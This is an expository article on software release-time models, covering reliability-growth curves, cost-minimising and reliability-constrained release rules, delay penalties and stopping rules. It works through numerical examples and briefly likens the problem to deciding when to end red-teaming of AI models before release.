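# When to release software: reliability-growth models, rival developers and the testing of AI systems

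## The release decision and the terms used to model it

Software release-time models are mathematical models of when a developer should stop testing a program and release it. Longer testing removes more bugs, but it costs money and keeps the product off the market. The models come from operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions. They build on software reliability theory, a branch of statistics that dates from the early 1970s and describes how a program's failures become rarer as testers find and fix bugs.

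Suppose a team tests a program for nine eight-hour periods and counts 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives these counts as typical test data. The program is clearly improving, and the next period will probably produce very few failures. The team can ship now or keep testing. It would help most to know how many mistakes remain in the program, but the counts don't show that.

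That number can be large even after months of testing. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, use data from two projects whose later fault counts are known. Testers of a database application of about 1.3 million lines removed 328 faults in 19 weeks. The total eventually reached 358, so about 8% of the known faults remained at week 19. Testers of a far smaller program, for real-time command and control, removed 136 faults in 21 weeks. The total reached 188 after three and a half years, so more than a quarter of the known faults remained when testing ended.

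Van Pul notes in *A General Introduction to Software Reliability* that testing can take more than a third of total development time. If a firm delays release to keep testing, a competitor may bring out the same product first, but an unreliable product sells badly and damages the firm's reputation.

Developers of AI models now face the same question. They search for harmful behaviour before release (red-teaming) and have to stop without knowing how much they missed. Each further week of searching costs money and delays the product, as it does for ordinary software.

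### Faults, failures and hazards

A *failure* is an event in which the running system does something unacceptable. A *fault* is a defect in a program that can cause a failure. A programmer introduces a fault by mistake, and it may remain in the source code for years without effect. It causes a failure only when the program runs and receives an input that triggers it. Whether behavior is unacceptable depends on what the users need, so a program can fail even while following its specification, if the specification is wrong. A slow answer can also be a failure if the requirements set a time limit.

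*Residual faults* are the faults still present at release, and the *release time*, T, is the length of testing before the product goes to users.

Testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a nontrivial program, because the combinations outnumber the feasible tests by many orders of magnitude. An input that works may differ by only one bit from one that fails. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, conclude that a developer can at best make a statistical claim, giving the probability that the program will run without failure for a given number of hours under a stated pattern of use. Reliability engineers call that pattern the operational profile, which lists the operations users perform and how often they perform each.

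The central quantity in such a claim is the *failure hazard*, the chance of a failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To get from a hazard to a probability, cut a period of use into many short steps. If the hazard is z, the program survives a step of length Δ with probability of about 1 − zΔ. Multiply the survival chances of all the steps together and let the steps shrink, and the product becomes exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard: the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

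1 − exp(−H).

Musa and Ackerman describe a project in which testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The failure rate at that point was about 0.85 per hour. The expected number of failures in one hour of use, H, is therefore about 0.85, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.85), or 57%. If nobody repairs anything, two hours of use give an H of 1.7 and a probability of 82%. H can exceed 1 because it is an expected number of failures, not a probability. H and the probability are nearly equal only when H is small. For example, an H of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%.

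The same formula follows from the Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur one at a time and at random. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures to telephone calls arriving at a switchboard. In a Poisson process, the numbers of events in separate intervals are independent, and the chance of exactly k events in an interval is H^k·exp(−H)/k!, where H is the expected number. Setting k to zero gives exp(−H). If the rate is constant, the process is *homogeneous*, which suits a finished program that nobody repairs. During testing, the rate falls because testers remove faults, so the process is *nonhomogeneous*, meaning that the expected number of events in an interval depends on when it begins as well as on how long it lasts.

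The *mean value function* m(t), the expected number of faults found by testing time t, fully specifies a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Its slope at t is the fault-finding rate at that time. The increase in m between two dates is the expected number of faults found between them, and it serves as H for that interval. A *reliability-growth model* is a statistical model of how failures become rarer as testers find and remove faults. Choosing a model of the Poisson type means choosing m(t).

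### From Jelinski–Moranda to Goel–Okumoto

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first reliability-growth models in 1972, and Shooman independently arrived at the same idea that year. They assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults and that each one contributes the same amount, b, to the hazard. The hazard is then b times the number of faults left, so it stays constant between failures and drops by b at each repair.

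The example used throughout is a program with 100 faults, each with a detection rate of b = 0.05 a week. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the hazard at the start of testing is 100 × 0.05 = 5 failures a week, so the first failure comes after about a day and a half on average. Once testers have removed 90 faults, the hazard is 0.5 a week and the average wait for the next failure is two weeks. When only one fault is left, finding it takes another 20 weeks on average. The last fault is no harder to find than any other, but the first failure comes much sooner because any of the 100 faults can cause it.

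In 1979 Goel and Okumoto replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. Let a be the expected number of faults at the start. Goel and Okumoto took the rate of finding faults to be proportional to the expected number not yet found:

dm/dt = b(a − m(t)), with m(0) = 0.

The solution is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)).

Differentiating the expected number of faults found by time t gives the fault-finding rate, ab·exp(−bt). Subtracting that number from a gives the expected number of residual faults after testing for time t, a·exp(−bt). The same result follows from considering each fault separately. Each fault has a constant hazard b of being found, so by the conversion above it is still hidden at time t with probability exp(−bt), and multiplying this probability by a gives the expected number of residual faults.

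The fault-finding rate is b times the expected number of residual faults, so a team that knew b could estimate the number of faults left by dividing its weekly count by b. In practice, it has to estimate a and b together from the failures seen so far. For the project with 98 failures, Musa and Ackerman fitted a model with the same curve and estimated an eventual total of about 105, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 115, so the program had perhaps seven faults left and possibly 17.

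The two models give different failure rates when testers find more or fewer faults than expected. Suppose that in the running example testers find 75 faults in the first 20 weeks, when the expected number is 63. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, 25 faults remain and the hazard is 1.25 a week. In the Goel–Okumoto model, with a and b held fixed, the rate at week 20 is still 1.84 a week, because it depends only on elapsed time. In that model a is the average number of faults, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 when a = 100. Lyu regards the models as indistinguishable for practical purposes. Because its rate changes smoothly, the Goel–Okumoto model makes it much easier to find a best release time with calculus.

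With a = 100 and b = 0.05 a week, the Goel–Okumoto formulas give these values:

| Release time T (weeks) | Faults found, m(T) | Residual faults | Fault-finding rate per week | Chance of a failure in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 1.84 | 83% |
| 40 | 86.5 | 13.5 | 0.68 | 48% |
| 60 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 80 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 9% |

The last column assumes a week of use that exercises the program as heavily as a week of testing did. For T = 40, the cumulative hazard is m(41) − m(40) = 0.66, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.66), or 48%. A product with thousands of users accumulates that much use in far less than a week.

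Every 20 weeks of testing removes 63% of the remaining faults, so each period removes fewer than the last: 63, then 23, then between eight and nine, then three. A few weeks without a new fault is weaker evidence than it seems that few faults remain. After week 60, the team has a 41% chance of finding nothing for four weeks, although the program still holds five faults on average. Whether testing from week 40 to week 60 is worth its cost depends on what a week of testing costs and what a fault costs once users meet it, neither of which the model includes so far.

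### What the model takes for granted

Goel and Okumoto's curve rests on a handful of assumptions, most of which Jelinski and Moranda had already made.

The models require faults to be independent, so that a failure from one does not change the chance of a failure from another. There are exceptions, such as a fault that crashes a program early and can keep testers from reaching the code that runs after it. Lyu thinks such dependence matters less in tests of a whole system than in tests of single units, and cites Musa's study of failure data from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation between failures.

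All faults have to be equally easy to find, but users do not have to exercise every part of the program equally. The rate b for a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it and how often those inputs occur, so a fault with many rarely entered triggers can have the same b as a fault with one common trigger. The condition does rule out a program in which some faults appear on the first day and others appear only after a rare coincidence.

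The model assumes that repairs are immediate and perfect. Assuming immediate repair is harmless, since a team that takes a week to fix a fault can count it once and ignore repeat failures until it is fixed. The assumption of perfect repair is harder to work around. If a fix introduces a new fault, a is no longer constant, and the subtraction no longer gives the number of residual faults.

Another assumption is that testing resembles use. If testers pick cases at random in the proportions of the operational profile, the hazard at the end of testing carries over to the field. Most testers sensibly avoid repeating cases that have already passed, so they encounter failures faster than users would. Musa and Ackerman allow for this with a testing-compression factor. In the project described above they used a factor of 2, meaning that they expected half as many failures per hour in operation as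 in the test laboratory. The correction works only if somebody can estimate the factor. A test team that has misjudged what users will do may equally encounter failures more slowly than users would.

Musa argued in 1975 that modellers should count execution time, the processor time a program uses, rather than calendar days, because a program that is not running cannot fail. According to Lyu, substantial evidence shows that reliability-growth models do better when they use execution time. The running example counts weeks, which is equivalent as long as the team does the same amount of testing each week.

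Few people who use these assumptions believe them literally. Van Pul calls independence, negligible repair time and perfect repair unrealistic. Littlewood and Sofer report in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that the 1972 model overestimated the reliability of programs in almost every data set they analysed.

The exponential curve has lasted anyway, and Lyu gives a mathematical reason. If every fault has its own detection rate, the expected number of finds by time t is a sum of terms 1 − exp(−rate × t), one for each fault. When that sum is expanded around the average rate, the leading term is a(1 − exp(−bt)), where b is the average. The Goel–Okumoto curve is therefore a first approximation to any model in which a finite number of faults are found independently at constant rates. The approximation gets worse as the rates spread out, because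 the next term in the expansion grows with their variance. The curve remains a common starting point. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* (Saxena, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) still takes the expected number of new finds to be proportional to the number of faults left, and adds warranties, patches and a varying testing effort.

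## The cost-minimising release date, 1979 to 1987

Okumoto and Goel (1979), in *Optimum release time for software systems*, added costs to the exponential curve and solved for the release date with the lowest expected total cost. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit them with being the first to solve the release problem for software.

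The model uses three costs: c1 for a fix during testing, c2 for a fix after release and c3 for a week of testing. In the running example these are 1, 11 and 5, in thousands of dollars. The gap between c1 and c2 is realistic. Huang and Lyu cite work by Boehm in which a fix in the field usually costs about ten times as much as a fix in testing, and Williams (2013), in *Optimal release policies for a software system with warranty cost*, puts the ratio at about 20. Part of the gap comes from costs other than programming, among which Kumar, Panwar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decisions on Software Release and Post-Release Testing*, count legal liability, unhappy customers, lost revenue and a damaged reputation.

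### Deriving the rule

If the team releases at time T, it has found m(T) faults in testing and users will eventually find the other a − m(T). The expected total cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T.

Putting in m(T) = a(1 − exp(−bT)) and collecting terms gives

C(T) = c1·a + (c2 − c1)·a·exp(−bT) + c3·T.

The first term is 100 in the running example and is the same whatever the release date, because every fault costs at least c1 to fix. The second term is the extra cost of faults that users find. It starts at 1,000 and shrinks by about 5% each week of testing. The third term grows by 5 a week.

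The slope of the cost curve is

C′(T) = c3 − (c2 − c1)·ab·exp(−bT).

The last part is the fault-finding rate, ab·exp(−bT), multiplied by the saving on each fault that testers catch before users do. Testing pays as long as that product exceeds c3. Setting the slope to zero and taking logarithms gives the Okumoto–Goel rule:

T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

The slope rises steadily with T, so there is only one such point, and it is a minimum. If ab(c2 − c1) does not exceed c3, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, so T* is zero.

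In the example, ab(c2 − c1)/c3 is 100 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 10. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, by 0.05 gives a release date of about 46 weeks. By then testers have found 90 faults and 10 remain.

| Release time T (weeks) | Fixes in testing | Fixes in the field | Cost of testing time | Total ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 63 | 405 | 100 | 568 |
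| 46 | 90 | 110 | 230 | 430 |
| 60 | 95 | 55 | 300 | 450 |
| 80 | 98 | 20 | 400 | 518 |

Testing from week 40 to week 60 is therefore not quite worth it, because it costs 100 and saves about 86 on field faults. The first six of those weeks, however, save at least as much as they cost.

*Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects* (Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy, 2016) states the rule without a logarithm, as a target failure rate. Testing ends when the rate has fallen to c3/(c2 − c1), which is 0.5 a week in the example. At that rate testers find one fault every two weeks, and each find saves 10, so a week of testing saves 5, the same as it costs.

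The cost curve is flat near its minimum, so any release date between week 35 and week 60 costs at most 5% more than the best one. The curve is steeper on the early side, however, and releasing 20 weeks too soon adds 72 to the cost, compared with 37 for releasing 20 weeks too late. A manager who is unsure of the best date should therefore lean towards a later one, provided that testing is the only cost of delay.

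### The rule on real failure data

Jain, Manjula and Gulati (2014), in *Cost optimization of a software reliability growth model with imperfect debugging*, apply the rule to a program of 21,700 lines in which testers found 136 faults in 25 hours of processor time. The Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to those data has a = 142.3 and b = 0.124 per hour. They assume that a fix costs $300 in testing and $900 in the field, and that an hour of testing costs $400. The rule then gives a release time of 26.4 hours, a little over an hour beyond the testing already done, with about five faults left and a total cost of about $56,500. The size and the counts match the command-and-control program described earlier, whose known faults eventually reached 188, so the fitted total of 142.3 faults was far too low.

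Nagaraju and Fiondella tested the rule on a record of 397 faults. They assumed that the program contained no others, and that a fix cost $100 in testing and $15,000 in the field, while each unit of testing time cost $20. They could then compute the actual cost of every possible release date. The cheapest was at 79,397 time units, with a cost of $1.92 million. With a and b fitted to the whole record, the rule gave 60,069 units, about a quarter too early. Because the cost curve is so flat, releasing then would have cost only about 4% more than the minimum.

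A real team can fit the curve only to the failures it has seen so far, so Nagaraju and Fiondella also refitted it every 500 units as the data came in. They found that releasing at the first point the rule allowed, 30,500 units, would have cost 21% more than the minimum.

### A product with a limited life

The cost function above assumes that users keep using the program until they have found every fault. Suppose instead that the product is withdrawn L weeks after testing begins. Users then find m(L) − m(T) faults rather than a − m(T), and the rest are never found. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) gives the resulting rule, which is to release at T* or at L, whichever comes first.

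A short life does not bring the release forward, because L counts from the start of testing, so another week of testing means one week less in the field. If the detection rate is the same in both places, testers find the same faults in that week that users would have found, and the only difference is that the faults are cheaper to fix. In the example, a life of 60 weeks lowers the cost from 430 to about 375, because five faults never appear, but the best release date is still week 46.

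If L is shorter than 46 weeks, the rule puts the release at the end of the product's life, so nobody uses it. Awasthi and Chaudhary take this to mean that field faults cost too much for the program to be worth using. The result also shows a gap in the cost function, which contains no revenue. A developer whose product earned money only after release would never choose to test it for its whole life.

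### Adding a reliability requirement

Software released at the date that minimises cost can still be unreliable. At week 46, the example program has ten faults and a 39% chance of failing in its first week of use. A customer or the developer's own management may refuse to accept that risk.

Yamada and Osaki (1985), in *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, therefore minimised the expected cost subject to a minimum reliability. They came back to the problem in *Optimal software release policies with simultaneous cost and reliability requirements* (1987). Reliability here means the probability of no failure during the first x weeks after release. By the conversion from cumulative hazard to probability, it is

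R(x | T) = exp(−[m(T + x) − m(T)]) = exp(−a·exp(−bT)·[1 − exp(−bx)]).

Requiring this to be at least R0 and solving for T gives the earliest acceptable date:

T_R = (1/b)·ln{a[1 − exp(−bx)]/(−ln R0)}.

For a 95% chance of a failure-free first week, x is 1 and R0 is 0.95. The expected number of failures in that week must be at most −ln 0.95, or 0.051. Releasing the software on the day testing starts would make it 100 × (1 − exp(−0.05)), or 4.88, so testing has to reduce it by a factor of 95. Dividing ln 95, which is 4.55, by 0.05 gives 91 weeks of testing.

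The cheapest date that meets the requirement is the later of T* and T_R. If T_R comes first, T* already meets the requirement. If T_R comes later, the developer should release at T_R, because cost rises after T*. In the example, the team releases at week 91, at a cost of 566 instead of 430.

Both calculations set a ceiling on the expected number of residual faults. The ceiling is c3/[b(c2 − c1)] at T*, which is 10, and −ln R0/[1 − exp(−bx)] at T_R, which is 1.05. The lower ceiling sets the release date. The cost ceiling is lower when testing is cheap or field faults are very expensive, and the reliability ceiling is lower when the developer bears little of the harm from a fault. The size of the program doesn't affect which ceiling is lower, because doubling a delays both dates by the same 14 weeks. For the program with 10 expected faults at T*, cost alone sets the date if the required reliability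 is 61% or less.

A binding requirement also implies a cost per field fault. The cost rule alone would give week 91 if each field fault cost about $96,000 instead of $11,000. A manager who insists on 95% is acting as if a field fault costs about $96,000, and can ask whether that figure is reasonable for this product.

Tighter reliability requirements add weeks of testing, but the total grows slowly. Raising the requirement from 95% to 97.5% halves the permitted chance of failure and adds 14 weeks. A 99% requirement needs 124 weeks in all.

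The result depends heavily on how much use goes into the "first week". If customers together use the program 100 times as heavily as the testers did, x is 100 and the same 95% requires 151 weeks, which is close to the maximum. With so much use, almost any remaining fault will appear, so the requirement becomes a 95% chance that the program contains no faults.

In *Nonhomogeneous Software Error Detection Rate Model*, Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera (1986) applied the combined cost and reliability rule to a record of actual failure times, using a modified growth curve. The rule has since become a standard part of release models, and Jain and colleagues and Williams both use it.

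### Late delivery

In the models described so far, a week of delay adds only the cost of the testers. Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release in 1983, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella. In 1984 Yamada and others considered both fixed and random delivery dates, according to Chang's *A Sequential Software Release Policy* (2004). A common assumption is that the penalty grows in proportion to the delay. *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986) combines this assumption with a reliability requirement, and Tanaka, Yamada and Ichimori (1995) use it to plan how much effort to put into testing.

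Suppose the contract sets delivery at week D and charges p for each week after that. Until D another week of testing costs c3. After D it costs c3 + p. The Okumoto–Goel rule gives one date for each price, and with p = 20 the two dates in the example are week 46 and week 14. The release then depends on where D falls:

- If D is later than week 46, the team releases at week 46, ahead of schedule.
- If D is earlier than week 14, the team releases at week 14 and pays for the delay.
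- If D lies between the two, the team releases exactly on the delivery date.

The last case applies to any contract with a penalty above 6.2 a week. If delivery is due at week 30, another week of testing at that point would save 11.2, which is more than the testers cost but less than the testers and the penalty combined. The release date therefore stays the same however large the penalty is above that level. The program ships with 22 faults, and a modest change in the cost of field faults would not change that number either. A team that always ships on the due date may be minimising cost.

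If the delivery date is uncertain, the price of another week rises gradually. Let G(T) be the probability that the date has already passed by week T. The expected penalty for one more week is then p·G(T), and the best release satisfies

ab(c2 − c1)·exp(−bT) = c3 + p·G(T).

Suppose the due date is equally likely to fall anywhere from week 20 to week 40, so that it still averages 30. The cost-minimising release time is then 27.6 weeks, about two weeks earlier than with a firm date of 30, and the team still has a 38% chance of being late.

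### The cost of delay

Most products have no contractual delivery date but still lose money by being late. Customers buy something else, or the season passes. The simplest way to represent such a market window is a constant delay cost, w, the profit lost for each week that release is put off. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that a delay cost of this kind can go straight into c3. The developer pays both amounts for every week before release and neither of them afterwards, so c3 becomes c3 + w throughout:

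T* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/(c3 + w)].

Setting w = 20 in the example raises the cost of each week before release from 5 to 25. The ratio inside the logarithm falls from 10 to 2, so T* falls from 46 weeks to 14, and the program ships with 50 faults. The total cost, including lost profit, is 947. Waiting until week 46 would have cost 1,351, more than the 1,100 for releasing with no testing.

Substituting T* into the formula for residual faults gives the main result on delay:

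residual faults at the best release date = (c3 + w)/[b(c2 − c1)].

The number of faults that users receive is proportional to the cost of time, c3 + w. The release date depends on the logarithm of that cost, so each doubling of the cost shortens testing by ln 2/b weeks, which is 13.9 weeks when b is 0.05.

| Delay cost w | Cost of time, c3 + w | Best release T* (weeks) | Residual faults | Total cost ($ thousand) | Chance of a failure-free first week |
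|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 46.1 | 10 | 430 | 61% |
| 5 | 10 | 32.2 | 20 | 622 | 38% |
| 15 | 20 | 18.3 | 40 | 867 | 14% |
| 20 | 25 | 13.9 | 50 | 947 | 9% |
| 35 | 40 | 4.5 | 80 | 1,079 | 2% |
| 45 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1% |

At a delay cost of w = 45, the first week of testing saves slightly less than it costs, and at any higher delay cost the developer releases at once.

The formula for residual faults does not include a, the initial number of faults. If careless programming doubles a to 200, the team with w = 20 tests for 28 weeks instead of 14 and still ships with 50 faults. If careful programming halves a to 50, the team ships on the first day, also with 50 faults. Within this model, better programming gets the product to users sooner and saves the developer money, but users find as many faults as before until a drops below the ceiling, which is 50 for this team.

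Better testing does leave users with fewer faults, because b is in the formula. Doubling b to 0.1 halves the faults left at release for any given cost of time. The effect on the release date is less obvious, because each week of testing achieves more, which is a reason to continue, but the faults also run out sooner. With w = 0, the best date moves from week 46 to week 30. With w = 20, the two effects cancel, and the team still releases at week 14, with 25 faults left instead of 50.

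A higher delay cost does not change T_R, the release date set by a reliability requirement, because T_R does not depend on any price. It does make the requirement more expensive to meet. Holding the example program until week 91 costs 136 more than the cheapest release when w is 0, and about 1,440 more when w is 20. The incentive to relax the requirement is therefore strongest for the products that would be least reliable if released without it.

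It is a strong assumption that every week of delay costs the same amount, w. Kumar and colleagues instead make the loss from late entry to the market proportional to the square of the release time, so each week of delay costs more than the one before. If this loss is scaled so that 50 weeks of delay cost 1,000, as they do with w = 20, the best release date in the example is 18.5 weeks, compared with 13.9 with a constant w, and 40 faults remain. The difference is larger for an urgent product. A high enough constant w removes testing altogether, but with a quadratic loss the first days of delay cost almost nothing, so some testing is always worthwhile if it would have been worthwhile without the loss. Neither form includes a rival who may release first, and whose decision can change the cost of a week's delay.

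### Changes to the curve and to the costs

The comparison between c3 + w and the saving from another week of testing also applies to other growth curves, but the closed formula for T* usually does not.

In some projects testers find few faults at first, then many, then few again, which gives an S-shaped curve. Awasthi and Chaudhary report that this shape generally appears when a project measures calendar time, and that Ohba traced it to faults that depend on one another. His formula is m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)·exp(−bt)]. The fault-finding rate is ab²t·exp(−bt), which starts at zero and peaks at t = 1/b, so it can equal (c3 + w)/(c2 − c1) at two times. Cost peaks at the earlier time and reaches a minimum at the later one. The developer still has to compare that minimum with the cost of releasing at once.

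Setting b to 0.1 in the S-shaped formula keeps the average time to find a fault at 20 weeks, so that the two curves can be compared. Without a delay cost, the best release date is week 45, almost the same as under the exponential curve. With w = 20, the cost rises from 1,100 to 1,139 in the first three and a half weeks, then falls to a minimum of about 1,004 at week 21.5. A team that judged testing by its first month would wrongly conclude that it was a waste of money. As w rises further, the best date is still about week 18 when w is just under 25, but above that the developer should not test at all.

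Imperfect repair makes a smaller difference. If each fix introduces a new fault with probability β, the number of faults in the program falls at the rate b(1 − β) instead of b, and the rule becomes

T* = {1/[b(1 − β)]}·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/(c3 + w)].

With β = 0.1 and no delay cost, the example program needs 51 weeks instead of 46. It again has ten faults at release, and fixing them in the field will add about one more.

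That calculation keeps a and b fixed. Fitting a new curve to the same data also changes a and b, which can move the release date in the other direction. Jain and colleagues fitted the record of 136 faults with a curve that allows for imperfect repair and a detection rate that changes partway through testing. It gave a release time of 19.9 hours, against 26.4 for the Goel–Okumoto curve, and a lower predicted cost. They call this a better release time. The new curve fits the data more closely, as expected with more parameters, but its lower predicted cost does not show that releasing earlier would actually have cost less.

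A warranty changes the costs and leaves the growth curve alone. Yamada (1994) brought one into the release problem, and Williams gives a formula in which the developer pays for field faults only during the warranty period. Let that period be W weeks from release. A fault still in the program at release will come to light within the warranty with probability 1 − exp(−bW), so the developer's expected cost for it is c2·[1 − exp(−bW)] instead of c2. Williams multiplies the field cost by a factor of this kind, with an allowance for discounting future payments. Without discounting, and with the cost of fixes in testing included, the rule is

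T* = (1/b)·ln(ab{c2·[1 − exp(−bW)] − c1}/(c3 + w)).

With no delay cost and a one-year warranty, the example team releases at week 44, two weeks earlier than before. With a 13-week warranty it releases at week 29 and leaves 23 faults in the program instead of 10. It releases earlier because about half of those faults will appear after the warranty ends, when the developer no longer pays for them, not because the program is better or the faults do less damage. Every version of the rule minimises the developer's cost, so users' losses affect the date only to the extent that c2 includes them.

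## Unknown fault counts and rare failures, 1984 to 2020

The Okumoto–Goel date depends on *a*, the expected number of faults in the program, which a team doesn't know while it is still testing. In 1988 Dalal and Mallows derived a rule that uses the number of faults found so far instead. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note with the same title as their paper, explains the rule and tries it on simulated data.

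### Stopping on the count so far

Suppose testers have found k faults by week t and had no idea beforehand how many to expect. Each fault had a chance of 1 − exp(−bt) of coming to light by then, so the program probably started with about k/(1 − exp(−bt)) faults. Subtracting k gives the estimated number still hidden:

k/(exp(bt) − 1).

In the next week testers will find about b times that many, and each find saves c2 − c1. Another week is worth its cost only if the total saving exceeds c3 + w. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

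k ≤ (c3 + w)·(exp(bt) − 1)/[b(c2 − c1)].

The right-hand side is a threshold that starts at zero and grows ever faster, while the count levels off, so the two eventually meet. In the running example with no delay cost, the threshold is 17 faults at week 20 and 90 at week 46. A program with 100 faults will on average have shown 90 of them by week 46, so the team stops at the Okumoto–Goel date. The count meets the threshold at about week 54 if the program has 150 faults and at about week 36 if it has 60. In all three cases about ten faults remain, and the team does not have to guess *a* in advance.

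The rule also changes how a team should interpret a high count. In the earlier example, the team found 75 faults in 20 weeks instead of the expected 63. The Jelinski–Moranda model then estimates that 25 faults remain, and the Goel–Okumoto model estimates 37. Dalal and Mallows's approach estimates 44, because a high count suggests that the program started with more faults than expected. Unless the team has good reason to trust its original estimate of a, it should plan to test for longer.

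The 2016 note simulates a program with 1,250 bugs and a detection rate of 0.02 per day. A day of testing costs five times as much as an early fix saves. The rule stops testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, almost exactly the true number. The test is easy because the simulated bugs fit the model's assumptions and the estimate of the detection rate uses the whole testing record, which a team deciding on day 82 would not have. If an early fix saved as much as a day of testing costs, the formula would extend testing to about day 166 and leave about 52 bugs.

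Estimating b during testing is hard. In a program with 100 faults and b = 0.05, testing finds an average of 39 faults by week 10 and 63 by week 20. With 200 faults and b = 0.019, the averages are 35 and 63. Chance can easily produce a difference of four faults at week 10, so the team could not tell the two programs apart. Yet the best release date is week 46 for the first and about week 107 for the second. Dalal and Mallows (1990) acknowledge that their original rule takes the distribution of fault-finding times as known, and they study two variants that relax this assumption.

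*Buying with Exact Confidence*, by Dalal and Mallows, gives a stopping rule that does not use costs, for teams that cannot put a price on a fault. The team chooses a number m and a confidence level, and stops testing at a point where, with that confidence, at most m faults remain. The guarantee holds however many faults the program had at the start, but again only if the distribution of fault-finding times is known.

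The 2016 note raises two further objections. First, fixing a bug often creates new ones, so discoveries may come in bursts instead of independently. Second, an early fix may save nothing in a free software package that perhaps nobody will use, and releasing the package is then an easy way to find out whether anyone needs it.

### Looking more than one week ahead

Comparing one week's cost with one week's saving leaves out the value of what the team will learn that week. Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that about four faults remain or about 16. The average is ten, and at ten faults the saving from another week of testing in the example equals its cost. If testers find nothing that week, the expected number of remaining faults falls to about eight and the team should stop. If they find something, it rises to about 12 and they should continue. Because the result helps the team make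 this choice, the week is worth more than the saving from the faults it uncovers.

A Bayesian sequential rule includes this value by finding the best decision after each possible result of the next round of testing, then averaging over those results. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) reviews the attempts to do this. Singpurwalla (1989, 1991) considered a two-stage problem, which still required complex computations. McDaid and Wilson (2001) found no neat solution for sequential testing under a Poisson process model.

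Morali and Soyer (2003) divide testing into stages. Each stage ends when testers find a fault or when a preset time runs out. They then modify the program, and its failure rate changes at random to a new value that depends on the old one. The total loss is the cost of all the stages plus a release loss, which rises with the failure rate of the program that goes to users. After each stage the team compares two quantities:

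- the expected release loss if it stops now;
- the expected cost of one more stage, plus the expected loss from making the best decision after that stage.

Testing stops if the first quantity is smaller. The second quantity includes a later decision of the same kind, so the calculation has to start from the last possible stage and work backwards. The number of possible test histories makes this difficult, so Morali and Soyer studied rules based on only one stage ahead and illustrated them with simulated and real failure data. Chang also chooses a new release time at every stage, using a state space model, in which the team infers a changing hidden quantity from the failures it sees.

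Looking one stage ahead works well when the gains from testing fall steadily. It would fail on the S-shaped curve described earlier, where testing loses money in the first weeks and earns it back later. When there are many faults, a single week of testing hardly changes the estimate, so learning from it has little value, and Dalal and Mallows's simple rule is close to optimal.

### Uncertain costs and repeated signals

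Minimising expected cost gives no weight to the risk of a much higher cost. Yang, Hu and Jia proposed a way to manage this risk in 2008, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella. Its size is easy to work out for the running example. In the Goel–Okumoto model the numbers of faults found before and after release are independent Poisson variables, so the variance of the total cost is

c1²·m(T) + c2²·[a − m(T)].

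For a release at week 46, the expected cost is 430 and the standard deviation is 36, and nearly all of that variation comes from field faults. Testing for a few more weeks raises the expected cost slightly but reduces the variation. The 95th percentile of cost, which the project has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is lowest for a release at about week 51.

That calculation treats a, b and the three costs as known. If they are uncertain, so is the release date. Ruggeri and Soyer cite two responses to this problem. Li, Xie and Ng (2010) measured how sensitive the release date is to the inputs, and Okamura, Dohi and Osaki (2011) calculated an interval for the date.

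In Nagaraju and Fiondella's test on 397 faults, releasing at the first release signal from the regularly refitted curve, at 30,500 time units, would have cost 21% more than the true minimum. Waiting for the signal to repeat would have cut the excess to about 5% after 20 more refits, and to 0.3% at the 42nd signal, at 51,000 units.

Waiting probably helps because the fitted curve moves up and down as new data arrive. The first signal is likely to come when testers have happened to find few faults for a while, which makes the program look better than it is. The number 42 has no general significance, because Nagaraju and Fiondella found it with hindsight on one dataset, and refitting twice as often would roughly double the number of signals in the same wait. They also doubt whether failure times alone contain enough information to predict the faults that testers have yet to find.

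### How well fitted curves have predicted

For the command-and-control program with 136 recorded faults, the Goel–Okumoto model's estimate of 142 total faults was far too low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that no growth model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can tell beforehand which will suit a project. They recommend running many models on the project's own failure data and checking which ones have been predicting well. With that check, they think accurate predictions are often possible at modest levels of reliability, as long as the test cases resemble real use.

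They also give a model's estimates of the mean time to the next failure at several points during the testing of a command-and-control system:

| Failures so far | Testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

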